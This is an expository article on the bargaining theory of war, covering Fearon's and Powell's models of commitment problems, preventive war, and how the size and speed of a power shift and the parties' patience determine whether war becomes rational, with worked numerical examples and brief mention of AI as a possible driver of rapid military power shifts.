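# Rapid Power Shifts, Commitment Problems and War

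## Why war between rational states needs explaining

The bargaining theory of war, a branch of international relations, treats war as a failed negotiation. It tries to explain why two states that both want something of value, usually territory, fight over it when they could have divided it. One explanation is a change in power. If one state will soon be much stronger than its neighbour, the neighbour may doubt any promise the rising state makes today and may prefer to fight while the odds are still good.

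The puzzle behind the theory comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon sorted existing explanations into three groups. The first blames irrational leaders, who overlook the harm war does or misjudge where their actions will lead. The second blames leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The third holds that even rational leaders who consider all the harm to their country can end up fighting. Fearon thought all three were important in practice but examined only the third. He found that most arguments in that group explained why a leader might find war attractive, but not why the two sides had failed to reach a settlement that both would have preferred.

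A settlement that both states prefer to war should exist because war is wasteful. Suppose two states fight over a province and one of them ends up with two thirds of it. Both would have been better off agreeing to the same border beforehand and avoiding the deaths, destruction and expense. This is true even if the war is short, and even if the winner gained more than it spent, since it could have had the same gain without fighting. Leaders know in advance that war will bring some losses, so we need to explain what stops them from reaching a settlement first.

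### The bargaining range

A state's *power* is its chance of winning a war if one breaks out now, written p for one side and 1 − p for the other. The *cost of war*, d, is the fraction of the stakes that fighting destroys. The *bargaining range* is the set of peaceful divisions of the stakes that both states prefer to fighting.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a territory worth 1. Their relative power will shift later, but this example uses only their current strength. The rising state would win a war today with probability p = 0.3, the winner would take the whole territory, and the fighting would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of its value. War is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average to the rising state, which will accept any peaceful share above that. War is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the declining state, so it will let the rising state have up to 0.44. Both states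 do better than war if the rising state gets between 0.24 and 0.44. In general, this range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is always d, the share of the value that war would destroy, which theorists call the *bargaining surplus*.

Fearon assumes that war costs each side a fixed amount rather than destroying a fraction of the stake, and he reaches the same result. In his example, two players can either agree on a split of $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off.

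The range exists wherever the border lies at the start. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev 2014), shows that at most one of the two states can dislike an existing border enough to fight over it. If the rising side in the example held only 0.10 of the territory, it would rather fight than accept that share. The declining side would rather hand over another 0.14, or even as much as 0.34, than go to war, so the border would move peacefully. Even a state with no chance of winning has some bargaining power, because its rival wants to avoid the destruction of war. If the rising side's chance were zero, the declining side would still give up as much as 0.20.

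Fearon's proof that a range always exists relies on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about it. Second, leaders do not seek risk for its own sake, so they would not prefer a coin toss for the whole stake to a certain half of it (he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the stake is divisible. He considered none of these assumptions very demanding.

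### Three ways bargaining fails

If a range exists and states still fight, something keeps them from finding a division inside it or from trusting one. Fearon's first explanation is *private information*, together with a motive to mislead. Each state knows better than its rival how good its troops are, what it plans and how much it is willing to suffer. A state that exaggerates its strength or resolve may get a better deal, so its rival has little reason to believe what it says. In the $100 illustration, if each player feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both.

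Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff, whose intelligence service knew Russia's weaknesses in the region well, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians. They would have dismissed a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and an honest account of Japan's war plan would have helped them defeat it. Slantchev describes the same problem in Korea in 1950, when China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country. Revealing them might have deterred the United States, or it might have exposed them to destruction by American bombers.

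It is less clear how often wars start because states do not know each other's military strength in particular. A rational leader who finds an opponent firmer than expected should conclude that the opponent is probably stronger than he thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis, although they very often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

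Another possible explanation is that the stake is *indivisible*. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and a quarrel over which one led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, both may fall outside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much. States can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. States could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts to avoid wars among families. Fearon suspects that when leaders reject such arrangements, it is usually because of domestic politics, for instance because nationalism limits what a government can concede.

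That leaves the *commitment problem*. A deal exists that both sides prefer to war, but one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can force it to comply. A homeowner and a builder can face the same problem when they agree on a price for a new kitchen that suits them both. Once the builder has torn out the old kitchen, he can ask for more, because the homeowner has nowhere to cook and another builder would take weeks to arrive. A homeowner who foresees this and has no court to turn to may decide to keep the old kitchen. Both then lose, even though the builder would gladly have bound himself to the original price.

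Finland faced a harsher version of this problem in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the better position to press for more, as his recent treatment of the Baltic states suggested he would. The Winter War followed. Fearon claims only that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have caused, or helped to cause, a costly war that both sides wished to avoid. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to Ukraine. If Ukraine ceded land to Russia without security guarantees, it could face a new demand a few years later.

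Slantchev's list of three replaces indivisible stakes with the cost of maintaining peace. If two states must keep large armies to protect a settlement, one war to remove the threat may cost less in the long run than arming indefinitely. In that case, there may be no bargaining range.

### What anarchy explains

Scholars of international relations use the word *anarchy* for the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements, not for chaos. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Man, the State, and War* (1959) made the idea central to the field, argued that wars occur because nothing exists to prevent them. Fearon found this incomplete because the absence of such an authority explains why states are free to fight but not why they would want to, given the losses war brings.

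Suppose the two states divide the territory worth 1 with a border that gives the rising side 0.35 and the declining side 0.65. War is worth 0.24 to the rising side and 0.56 to the declining side, so as long as their relative strength stays the same, both do better by keeping the agreement and neither needs a court to make it do so. Anarchy begins to matter when one of them can foresee a time when breaking the deal will be worthwhile. This may happen because their relative strength has changed, because the deal itself handed over something that adds to strength, as the Finnish islands would have done, or because whoever attacks first gains an advantage that no border can offset.

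Even if a state sincerely wants to bind itself, Slantchev points out, its rival will judge the promise by the incentives that state will have when the time comes to keep it. States have weaker substitutes for a court, such as threatening to stop cooperating with a partner who cheats. This can work if both care enough about their future dealings, but not if cheating could remove the victim for good. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would prevent any retaliation.

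Anarchy is also constant, so, as Fearon concedes, it cannot explain why only some disputes end in war. The difference must come from the particulars of each dispute, such as how far power is about to shift and how much a war would cost relative to the stakes.

### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

A state starts a *preventive war* to halt or escape a loss of power that it expects over months or years. It launches a *pre-emptive attack* because it thinks the other side is about to strike. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, distinguishes the two terms, which politicians often confuse. He treats prevention as a motive that arises when leaders see their military power and potential declining relative to a rising adversary and fear what will follow.

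Pre-emption makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage. If the rising side wins with probability 0.5 when it attacks first and 0.1 when its rival does, and war still destroys 20 percent of the value at stake, the rising side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from attacking. The declining side can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from attacking, so it will leave the rising side no more than 0.28. No border gives both sides as much as they expect from striking first. If the rising side's chances were instead 0.4 and 0.2, any border giving it between 0.32 and 0.36 would be stable. When war destroys 20 percent, no border is stable once the gap between the two chances exceeds 0.25. Both states would still prefer many peaceful divisions to an actual war, since they cannot both strike first, but they cannot trust each other to respect such a division.

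Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused wars. In July 1914, European leaders apparently thought the advantage of striking first was very large, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and they began to worry about it only late in the crisis. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems more likely to cause war.

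He thought preventive motives were more common and more important. In 1914 German leaders were willing to run a serious risk of general war partly because they feared that Russian military power would keep growing over the following years, a longer-term concern than who would strike first, which was a matter of days. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though Slantchev considers this somewhat exaggerated.

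Slantchev sees the same mechanism behind preemptive and preventive attacks, because a state that is struck first suddenly loses power. The remedies differ, however. For about fifteen years after 1949, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack. Protecting weapons better reduces that danger, but it does less for a state whose rival is growing faster.

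Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of preventive war because a lead in the technology might bring a large military advantage within years. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller warns that leaders who believe a rival is close to such an advantage may attack even if the belief is wrong. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest a related idea, that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike, but Lonergan (2025) considers this hype in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. The question is whether, and by how much, a power shift that AI drives and compresses into years should raise the estimated risk of war above the rate seen in past transitions.

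## How an expected shift in power can make war rational

A rising state could try to prevent a war by promising its neighbour a generous share of the disputed territory, both now and later. But when the time comes to keep the later part of that promise, the rising state no longer has much reason to do so. In his 1995 article, Fearon modelled this with two states that redivide the same territory in every period while their relative power changes. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell used a version in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the stakes, and derived a simple rule for how large the change in power must be before war follows.

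Both states in the model know everything relevant, including how much power will shift and when. Powell made this assumption because private information explains some wars poorly. After several years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength and determination well, yet they often keep fighting. Britain's decision to fight in 1939 is also hard to explain by uncertainty alone. In a model where uncertainty is the only obstacle to peace, a state that learns its rival's terms always accepts them, because it prefers conceding to fighting. But British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they grew surer of his aims.

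### The declining side's choice

Suppose the disputed territory yields a benefit worth 1 in every period. In the first period, the rising side would win a war with probability p. From the second period on, that probability is p + D, where D is the size of the shift. In each period, the declining side proposes a division, which the rising side either accepts or rejects by going to war. The winner of a war holds the whole territory forever, but the fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of its value.

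Both states value a benefit one period away at δ times its value today. The *discount factor* δ is a number between 0 and 1, and it is near 1 for patient states. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10 if δ is 0.9.

If the declining side fights at once, it wins with probability 1 − p and can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising side could secure (p + D)(1 − d) per period by fighting and will accept nothing less. The declining side can keep only the remainder, so waiting is worth at most

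1 + δ[1 − (p + D)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

The declining side attacks if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

[δ(p + D) − p](1 − d) > d.

When both states are very patient, δ is close to 1 and having the whole territory for one period hardly matters. The condition then becomes

D(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining party gains by fighting at today's odds rather than facing a stronger rival later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

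In the earlier example, p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, so fighting now gives the declining side an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period. If the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by 0.4, to 0.7, it will soon be able to secure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving the declining side 0.44. A patient declining side therefore attacks. If the jump is only 0.2, the rising side will be able to secure 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the declining side can keep 0.60, which is better than war. At a jump of 0.25, a patient declining side does equally well by fighting or not fighting.

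A permanent border giving the rising side 0.34 lies within today's bargaining range, so both sides would prefer it to this war. But one period later, the rising side could get 0.56 by going to war, so it would no longer settle for 0.34.

In this model the declining side starts the war, since its rival gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Germany may still fit the model, because a rising state can expect to decline later. Powell notes that Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45 and that he meant to act by then at the latest.

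### How large the shift must be

Dividing both sides of the condition by 1 − d shows that the shift must exceed d/(1 − d). The table gives this threshold for very patient states and the chance of winning that a rising side would have to reach if it started at 0.3.

| Fraction of the stakes that war destroys (d) | Shift needed for war, d/(1 − d) | New chance of winning, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
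| 0.1 | 0.11 | above 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | above 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | above 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | above 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | impossible |

The shift in power needed to make war rational rises faster than the share of the stakes that war destroys, because destruction discourages war in two ways. It reduces what the declining side can win today, and it also reduces what the rising side could gain by fighting later, which limits how much it can demand. Once war destroys half of what is at stake, no shift is large enough, because the probability of winning cannot rise by more than 1.

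These thresholds depend on who sets the terms. Here the declining side makes the offers, so it gives its rival just enough to prevent war and keeps the entire bargaining surplus. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands, so the declining side gets only what it would get from war. In the example, a jump of 0.2 would then leave the declining side with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period instead of 0.60, so it would rather fight now for 0.56. When the rising side has all the bargaining power and both states are very patient, even a small shift leads to war. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the threshold is half the figure in the table, or 0.125 when war destroys 20 percent.

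A shift above the threshold in the table therefore leads to war no matter which state makes the offers, provided both states are patient enough. A smaller shift may still lead to war if the declining state expects its stronger rival to take most of the surplus.

### The general inefficiency condition

The same reasoning applies to conflicts other than war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, considers any two parties that divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use some costly form of power to secure a share. He shows that bargaining must fail if, on every path that would avoid the waste, there comes a point at which

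δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁(t) is the payoff the rising side can guarantee itself from period t onwards, whatever its rival does. In the war model, this is its expected payoff from fighting. M₂(t) is the same for the declining side, and B is the total value of everything to be divided, now and in the future. The left side of the inequality is the increase, after discounting, in what the rising side can guarantee itself, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. Under this *inefficiency condition*, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the surplus.

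For very patient states, the example gives these quantities as averages per period. The rising side can guarantee itself 0.24 now and 0.56 after a jump of 0.4, an increase of 0.32. The declining side can guarantee itself 0.56 by fighting today, so the surplus is 1 − 0.24 − 0.56 = 0.20. Bargaining fails because the increase exceeds the surplus. With a jump of 0.2, the increase is only 0.16, and the surplus covers it. With the larger jump, the declining side can insist on 0.56 today and the rising side can insist on 0.56 tomorrow, for a total of 1.12 of a territory worth 1.

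Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite would lose little by overthrowing an elected government during a recession. The poor majority would like to prevent the coup by promising several years of low taxes. Once the economy recovers, however, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, and the majority has no reason to keep taxes low. The elite foresees this and seizes power during the recession. In a model of secession by Fearon, rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak because they expect it to recover and withdraw its concessions.

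The condition never holds if the parties face the same situation in every period, because the amount each can guarantee itself does not grow. Anarchy alone therefore cannot meet the condition. The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary, so war can have other causes even when the shift is small.

It is uncertain how many real wars meet this condition. In a 1999 book, Powell suggested that differences in economic growth change military power too little to cause war in this way, though he thought it extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. The shift in a single period must exceed the surplus, so a large change spread over many periods may never meet the condition.

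### First strikes and strategic ground

Powell applies the same rule to pre-emptive attacks. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival at once. In the earlier example of pre-emption, the rising side could expect 0.40 from striking first but only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if its rival struck first. If the rival holds back, the amount the rising side can secure therefore grows by 0.32, again more than the surplus of 0.20. Because the rule is the same, that example has the same threshold as preventive war, a gap of 0.25 between the two probabilities.

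Conceding strategic territory, such as the islands Stalin wanted from Finland, also shifts power toward the state that gains it. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. One might expect a state to fight before giving up such territory.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) found that a demand for territory that would make a state stronger does not necessarily lead to war. If small pieces of territory bring only small changes in power, the stronger side can take a little at a time, always asking for just less than its opponent would fight to keep. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals the share of the territory it holds, the discount factor is 0.9, and war would cost its opponent the equivalent of controlling the whole territory for two periods. The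 state can then demand another 2 percent of the territory in each period. If it starts with half, its opponent expects the equivalent of three periods of full control whether it fights or concedes, so it concedes. Fighting and conceding are again equally good for the opponent at the next demand, and it can lose most of its territory without ever having a reason to fight.

War becomes possible when gaining a particular place, such as a mountain pass or a river, abruptly increases a state's power. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in power can cause war if the states are sufficiently patient. Powell considers this result fragile because Fearon assumes that the state gaining ground sets the terms and that war has a fixed cost, which becomes negligible compared with an endless stream of benefits as states grow more patient. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the benefits and the state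 losing ground sets the terms, the jump must exceed d/(1 − d) to cause war. For example, if war destroyed 20 percent of the benefits, gaining a ridge would have to add more than 0.25 to the probability of winning, which few single positions are likely to do.

Powell also treats an indivisible stake as a commitment problem. If two states dispute a holy site that only one can hold, they could draw lots that give each the same chance of winning as a war would. If those chances are 0.3 and 0.7, both states expect more from the draw than from fighting, where their expected payoffs are 0.24 and 0.56. But the loser of the draw may go to war anyway.

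Slantchev explains war by the cost of maintaining peace, which falls outside the rule because it involves no shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell shows that very patient states face this choice between continued deterrence and war when war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on arms.

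### What the result assumes

The derivation assumes that nobody can enforce an agreement between the two states and that the rising side can hand over only a limited amount in one period. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7. The declining side can expect 5.6 in total from fighting and at most 4.96 from waiting. An immediate extra transfer of 0.64, perhaps in money or other territory, would make up the difference and still leave the rising side with 4.4, far more than the 2.4 it expects from war. War happens because the rising side cannot use its future gains to make that transfer now.

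Both states must also foresee the shift and be unable to prevent it by negotiation. If the rising state could give up a weapons programme, for example, it might remove the reason for war by limiting its future strength.

The assumption that war settles the dispute is harder to defend. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) points out that if a commitment problem causes a war, the fighting should somehow remove that problem before the war ends. In the basic model, it does so by eliminating one of the states. But 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory for either side.

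The declining side may decide differently if a war can end in a truce, after which the rising side still grows as expected. If the rising side's chance of winning then reaches 0.7, the declining side keeps 0.44 of a territory that is now worth only 0.8, or about 0.35 per period. A decisive war would give it 0.56 on average, and waiting would give it 0.44. A very patient declining side should therefore attack only if the chance of a decisive war is above about 42 percent. In the historical data, 37 wars, or 36 percent, ended in total victory. That figure probably understates how often war can stop a rival's rise, since a negotiated peace may also disarm the loser or remove the source of its growth.

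### How fighting can make peace possible

Leventoğlu and Slantchev model how a war can end while both sides survive. Two sides fight over a prize in a series of battles and can negotiate before each one. A battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one side to collapse, leaving the survivor with everything that remains. A side that attacks while its opponent has stopped fighting runs no risk of collapse in that battle. Any peace therefore creates an opportunity for a surprise attack, and it lasts only if each side expects retaliation severe enough to deter one.

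In their numerical example, the prize is worth 12 units and each side begins with resources of 30. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and has an 18 percent chance of ending in one side's collapse. At the start, a surprise attack is worth about 37.3 to either side. An equal split of the prize and all resources, 72 units in total, gives each only 36, so peace is impossible. Each battle leaves less to capture. After twelve battles, 48 units remain, and a surprise attack is worth slightly less than the 24 that each side would get from an equal split. The two sides can now make peace, although each ends up with less than the 30 it had before the war. Either would have done better to give up the prize at the beginning.

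Both sides' willingness to negotiate prolongs this war. If each side could convincingly threaten to punish a surprise attack by fighting until one of them collapsed, peace would be possible after five battles. Neither side believes such a threat, because both know they would settle at the next opportunity. Surprise attacks therefore remain too tempting until another seven battles have used up more of the resources.

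The example shows that a war can end in negotiation, but it makes such endings rarer than they were historically. The chance that both sides survive twelve battles is 0.82^12, or about 9 percent. In the other 91 percent of cases one side collapses first, whereas most of the historical wars ended before total victory. The two sides in the model can also negotiate before every battle, but Fearon observes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that in many real wars, leaders on both sides seem to decide to fight for a while and see whether they can win. He thinks the lack of an enforceable deal may explain some of this reluctance to bargain.

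Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect their result to apply to other rapid shifts in power because the underlying problem is the same, but it fits surprise attack better than economic or technological growth. Battles use up the resources that make a surprise attack attractive, whereas a state that was growing faster than its rival before the war may continue to do so after an armistice. A preventive war that ends in negotiation therefore solves the declining state's problem only if the fighting or the peace terms slow its rival's growth.

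## What counts as fast: size, speed and patience

The one-period rule describes a shift in power that happens all at once. But economic growth and rearmament take years, and the rising side can make concessions in the meantime. Whether a gradual shift leads to war depends partly on how much the declining side can collect before its position worsens.

### What a period stands for

In these models, a *period* is the time in which one side can deliver concessions before power moves again. Its length isn't fixed, but it matters because nobody can enforce a promise about later periods. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell shows that when the rising side makes the offers, the most it can credibly promise is everything available today plus what the declining side could still get by fighting in the next period.

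If the annual discount factor is 0.90, one year of full control over the territory is worth 10 percent of its total present and future value, five years are worth 41 percent, and one month is worth less than 1 percent. A rising side whose power will jump next month therefore has almost nothing to offer before then.

Outside money can ease this limit. Powell mentions capital markets and foreign aid, either of which would let the rising side pay more now than the territory currently yields. The rising side would still need a lender who trusts it to repay once it is strong.

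### Many small steps

Slow shifts can lead to war even when each step is below the one-period threshold. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.7 in four annual steps of 0.1, and war would destroy 20 percent of the territory's value. Each step is far below the threshold of 0.25, but the declining side anticipates all four. If its discount factor is 0.95, it would rather fight now than go through them.

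In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), the political scientist Colin Krainin found that a slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may begin when the shift is already under way.

A simple bound shows why small steps add up. Suppose the shift ends after n years. The best the declining side can hope for in peacetime is to hold the whole territory until then. Afterwards the rising side can secure (p + D)(1 − d) per year by fighting, so the declining side keeps at most the remainder. Averaged over all years, with discounting, peace is worth at most

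1 − δⁿ(p + D)(1 − d)

to the declining side. Fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − d). No lasting peace is possible if the second amount is larger, which is the case when

(1 − d)[(1 − p) + δⁿ(p + D)] > 1.

With n = 1, this reduces to the one-period condition. In the four-step example, δⁿ is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so peace is worth at most 1 − 0.81 × 0.56, or about 0.54, which is less than the 0.56 from fighting now.

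The table gives the longest time a steady shift can take and still cause war, assuming the rising side starts at 0.3 and war destroys 20 percent of the territory's value. These figures are calculated from the inequality and are not estimates from Krainin's work or historical data.

| Size of the shift (D) | Discount factor 0.90 | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never | never | never |
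| 0.3 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.4 | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 11.9 years |
| 0.5 | 3.6 years | 7.3 years | 18.5 years |
| 0.7 | 5.7 years | 11.7 years | 29.6 years |

"Large" and "rapid" are therefore two separate conditions. A shift of 0.2 does not cause war even if it happens overnight. A shift of 0.7, which makes the rising side certain to win, does not cause war between states with a discount factor of 0.90 if it takes six years. The declining side can gain enough during those six years that the eventual loss does not justify a war.

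Speed matters much less to patient states than to impatient ones. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, δⁿ stays close to 1 even for a shift that takes decades. The inequality then turns back into D(1 − d) > d, so only the total size of the shift matters.

In this model, the rising side has good reason to go without any share for several years because of what it will be able to demand later. If the shift takes 4.7 years and the discount factor is 0.95, waiting with nothing is worth an average of 0.44 per year to the rising side, while fighting today is worth 0.24.

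### When the rising side sets the terms

The table assumes that the declining side makes the offers. If the rising side makes them, as in Powell's chapter, the declining side can expect nothing better in future than the value of fighting, so this year's benefits have to make up for all of this year's loss of power.

With a discount factor of 0.90, fighting now is worth 5.6 in total to the declining side in the example. If the rising side's chance of winning will be 0.1 higher next year, fighting next year will be worth 4.8, or 4.32 at today's value. The declining side would need at least 1.28 this year to make waiting worthwhile, but the territory yields only 1, so the declining side attacks.

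With a discount factor of 0.90, the largest first step that avoids war is about 0.061. A steady shift of 0.4 therefore causes war if it takes less than about 6.5 years, compared with 2.3 years when the declining side sets the terms. The limit rises to about 13.8 years with a discount factor of 0.95 and about 35.6 years with 0.98. The total size of the shift also matters less here. At a discount factor of 0.90, a single step of 0.07 would cause war even if power never shifted again.

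By the same calculation, a war can begin in the middle of a shift. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning grows by 0.01 in the first year, 0.02 in the second, 0.05 in the third and 0.10 in the fourth, again with a discount factor of 0.90. In the first three years, the declining side needs at most 0.90 of the territory's annual yield to stay at peace, and the rising side can give it that much. Before the fourth step, the declining side needs about 1.22, which is more than the whole yield, so it attacks, even though both states knew this would happen. A few quiet years at the start of an accelerating shift are therefore weak evidence that the rest will be peaceful.

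### How patient states are

The limit for the same shift ranges from 2.3 to 11.9 years depending on the discount factor, so it matters a lot how the discount factor is interpreted. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) give two interpretations in *Stall Wars*. An actor may prefer benefits sooner, or it may be unsure how long the interaction will continue. On the second interpretation, a leader who cares only about what happens while he is in office has a discount factor of 0.90 if his chance of losing office each year is 10 percent, and 0.98 if it is 2 percent.

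Models of war usually give both states the same discount factor. Spaniel and colleagues regard this as a convenience with little empirical support. They cite research suggesting that autocrats generally have longer time horizons than democratic leaders because they face less competition and no term limits, though an autocrat who fears a coup may care mostly about the next few months. Other studies they cite find that governments are more likely to last another year if their leader has been in office a long time, the economy is growing and the country is not under sanctions. If leaders are more patient when they are more likely to stay in office, a ten-year shift in power might frighten a secure government into war but not an insecure one.

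According to Spaniel and colleagues, David Edelstein's 2017 work on time horizons found that the incentive for preventive war is strongest when the declining state is patient and the rising state is impatient. The example is consistent with this finding. Suppose the shift from 0.3 to 0.7 takes 13 years. If both states have a discount factor of 0.98, the declining state can expect up to 0.57 per year from peace and 0.56 from war, so the two states can avoid fighting.

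Now suppose that the rising side's discount factor is only 0.90. A peace in which it receives nothing for the first 13 years is then worth 0.14 to it, so it would rather fight at once, which is worth 0.24. To prevent that, the declining side would have to give up nearly all of the first year's benefits, which lowers what it can expect from peace to 0.55. Each side now has a reason to fight, although power is shifting exactly as before.

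Differences in patience can cause war even when power does not shift. In the model of Spaniel and colleagues, a weak and impatient side holds much of the disputed good while the fighting lasts. It fights to keep that share for as long as it can, even if it expects to lose in the end. The stronger and more patient side fights for what it will hold after the war. The Tamil Tigers started a war for a separate state in Sri Lanka in 1983 and lost it, but for more than two decades they governed territory with its own courts and bank.

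In that model, war occurs only if the conflict is of moderate length. If it ends at once, the weak side has no time to enjoy its share, and if it never ends, the strong side gains nothing by waiting. Two equally patient states always settle in the model, but when power is shifting, equally patient states can still fight, and they are most likely to do so when both are very patient.

### What could move power this quickly

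Powell doubts that real shifts are often large enough, partly because states choose how much to spend on arms. A state whose economy suffers a shock can partly make up for it by spending a larger share of its income on the military. Most models of war leave out this choice and take the shift in power as given.

The best statistical evidence that Powell found comes from American state politics, where power can shift suddenly. A party that wins a few more seats may gain control of the whole legislature, because the rules give a bare majority large advantages. Rui de Figueiredo studied when parties give the governor a line-item veto, the right to strike out single items of spending. He predicted that a party would do this when it controlled the legislature for the moment but more often held the governorship, because the veto could protect its policies after it lost its majority. His data supported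 this prediction. With Richard Vanden Bergh, he also found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they expected to lose power soon. These rules make policies harder to reverse.

These studies support the general idea that actors will give something up to protect themselves against an expected loss of power. They provide little evidence on how often states face a loss large and sudden enough to lead to war. No rule gives a state control of everything after a small military gain, and Powell thinks the source of rapid shifts is much less clear when institutions are weak.

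Allies are one possible source of rapid shifts, because the balance between two states can change within days if a third changes sides. In a study of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945, Fearon and David Laitin found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the war. Most of these changes seemed to have causes outside the war. This suggests that outsiders can alter the balance quickly, but it is evidence about how wars end, not how they start.

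### Systems of several states

Nearly all of these results come from models with two states. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman 2016) allows any number of countries, whose military strength changes partly at random and partly with how much they choose to consume. Each country knows everything relevant about the others. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and spreads quickly through the whole system.

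This result agrees with the two-state results on the dangers of patience, and it does not require anyone to foresee a particular shift. Strength keeps changing, and no agreement can bind the countries in all circumstances. But the result describes a limiting case, and it does not estimate how often or how soon war should occur among states with ordinary patience.

Krainin and Wiseman find that when countries have limited patience, peace is easier to sustain if they have equal military strength or if some mechanism preserves existing inequalities. An unequal balance of power therefore need not be dangerous if it is stable. The number of countries has no consistent effect.

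Studies of systems in which power does not change over time also reach different conclusions about how a third state affects the risk of war. Krainin (2014), in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, modeled three players with no private information and no change over time, and found that they always avoid war, though the threat of it shapes their alliances. Gallop (2016) used another three-player model and found that a third state can make war unavoidable even when everyone is fully informed and no commitment problem exists. Since both models leave out private information and shifting power, the difference must come from how they represent the dispute and the bargaining. Neither result gives a general reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk of war just because more than two states are involved.

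### A threshold, not a rate

In these models, any given set of numbers leads either to war or to peace. A change in the speed of a shift matters only if it moves the case across the threshold between the two, so the risk of war does not rise steadily as shifts get faster.

When the declining side sets the terms, compressing the same shift of 0.4 from ten years to four can turn peace into war, depending on the discount factor. At 0.90, the shift is too slow to cause war over either period, and at 0.98 it is fast enough over both. At 0.95, the four-year shift causes war but the ten-year shift does not. The models do not cover a shift that is over before the rival can react.

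War becomes a matter of probability only when some of the inputs are uncertain. In one example from Powell's chapter, the yield of the disputed territory varies randomly from one period to the next, perhaps with the economy. In a bad year the rising side has less to offer, so a shift that would normally be harmless can lead to war.

Suppose the rising side sets the terms, the discount factor is 0.90, and the yield is equally likely to be anything between 0.6 and 1.4. If the rising side's chance of winning is now 0.3 and about to grow by 0.02, the chance of war this year is 13 percent. It is 31 percent for an increase of 0.04, 49 percent for 0.06 and 85 percent for 0.10. If the yield were always 1, the chance of war would be zero for the first three increases and 100 percent for the last.

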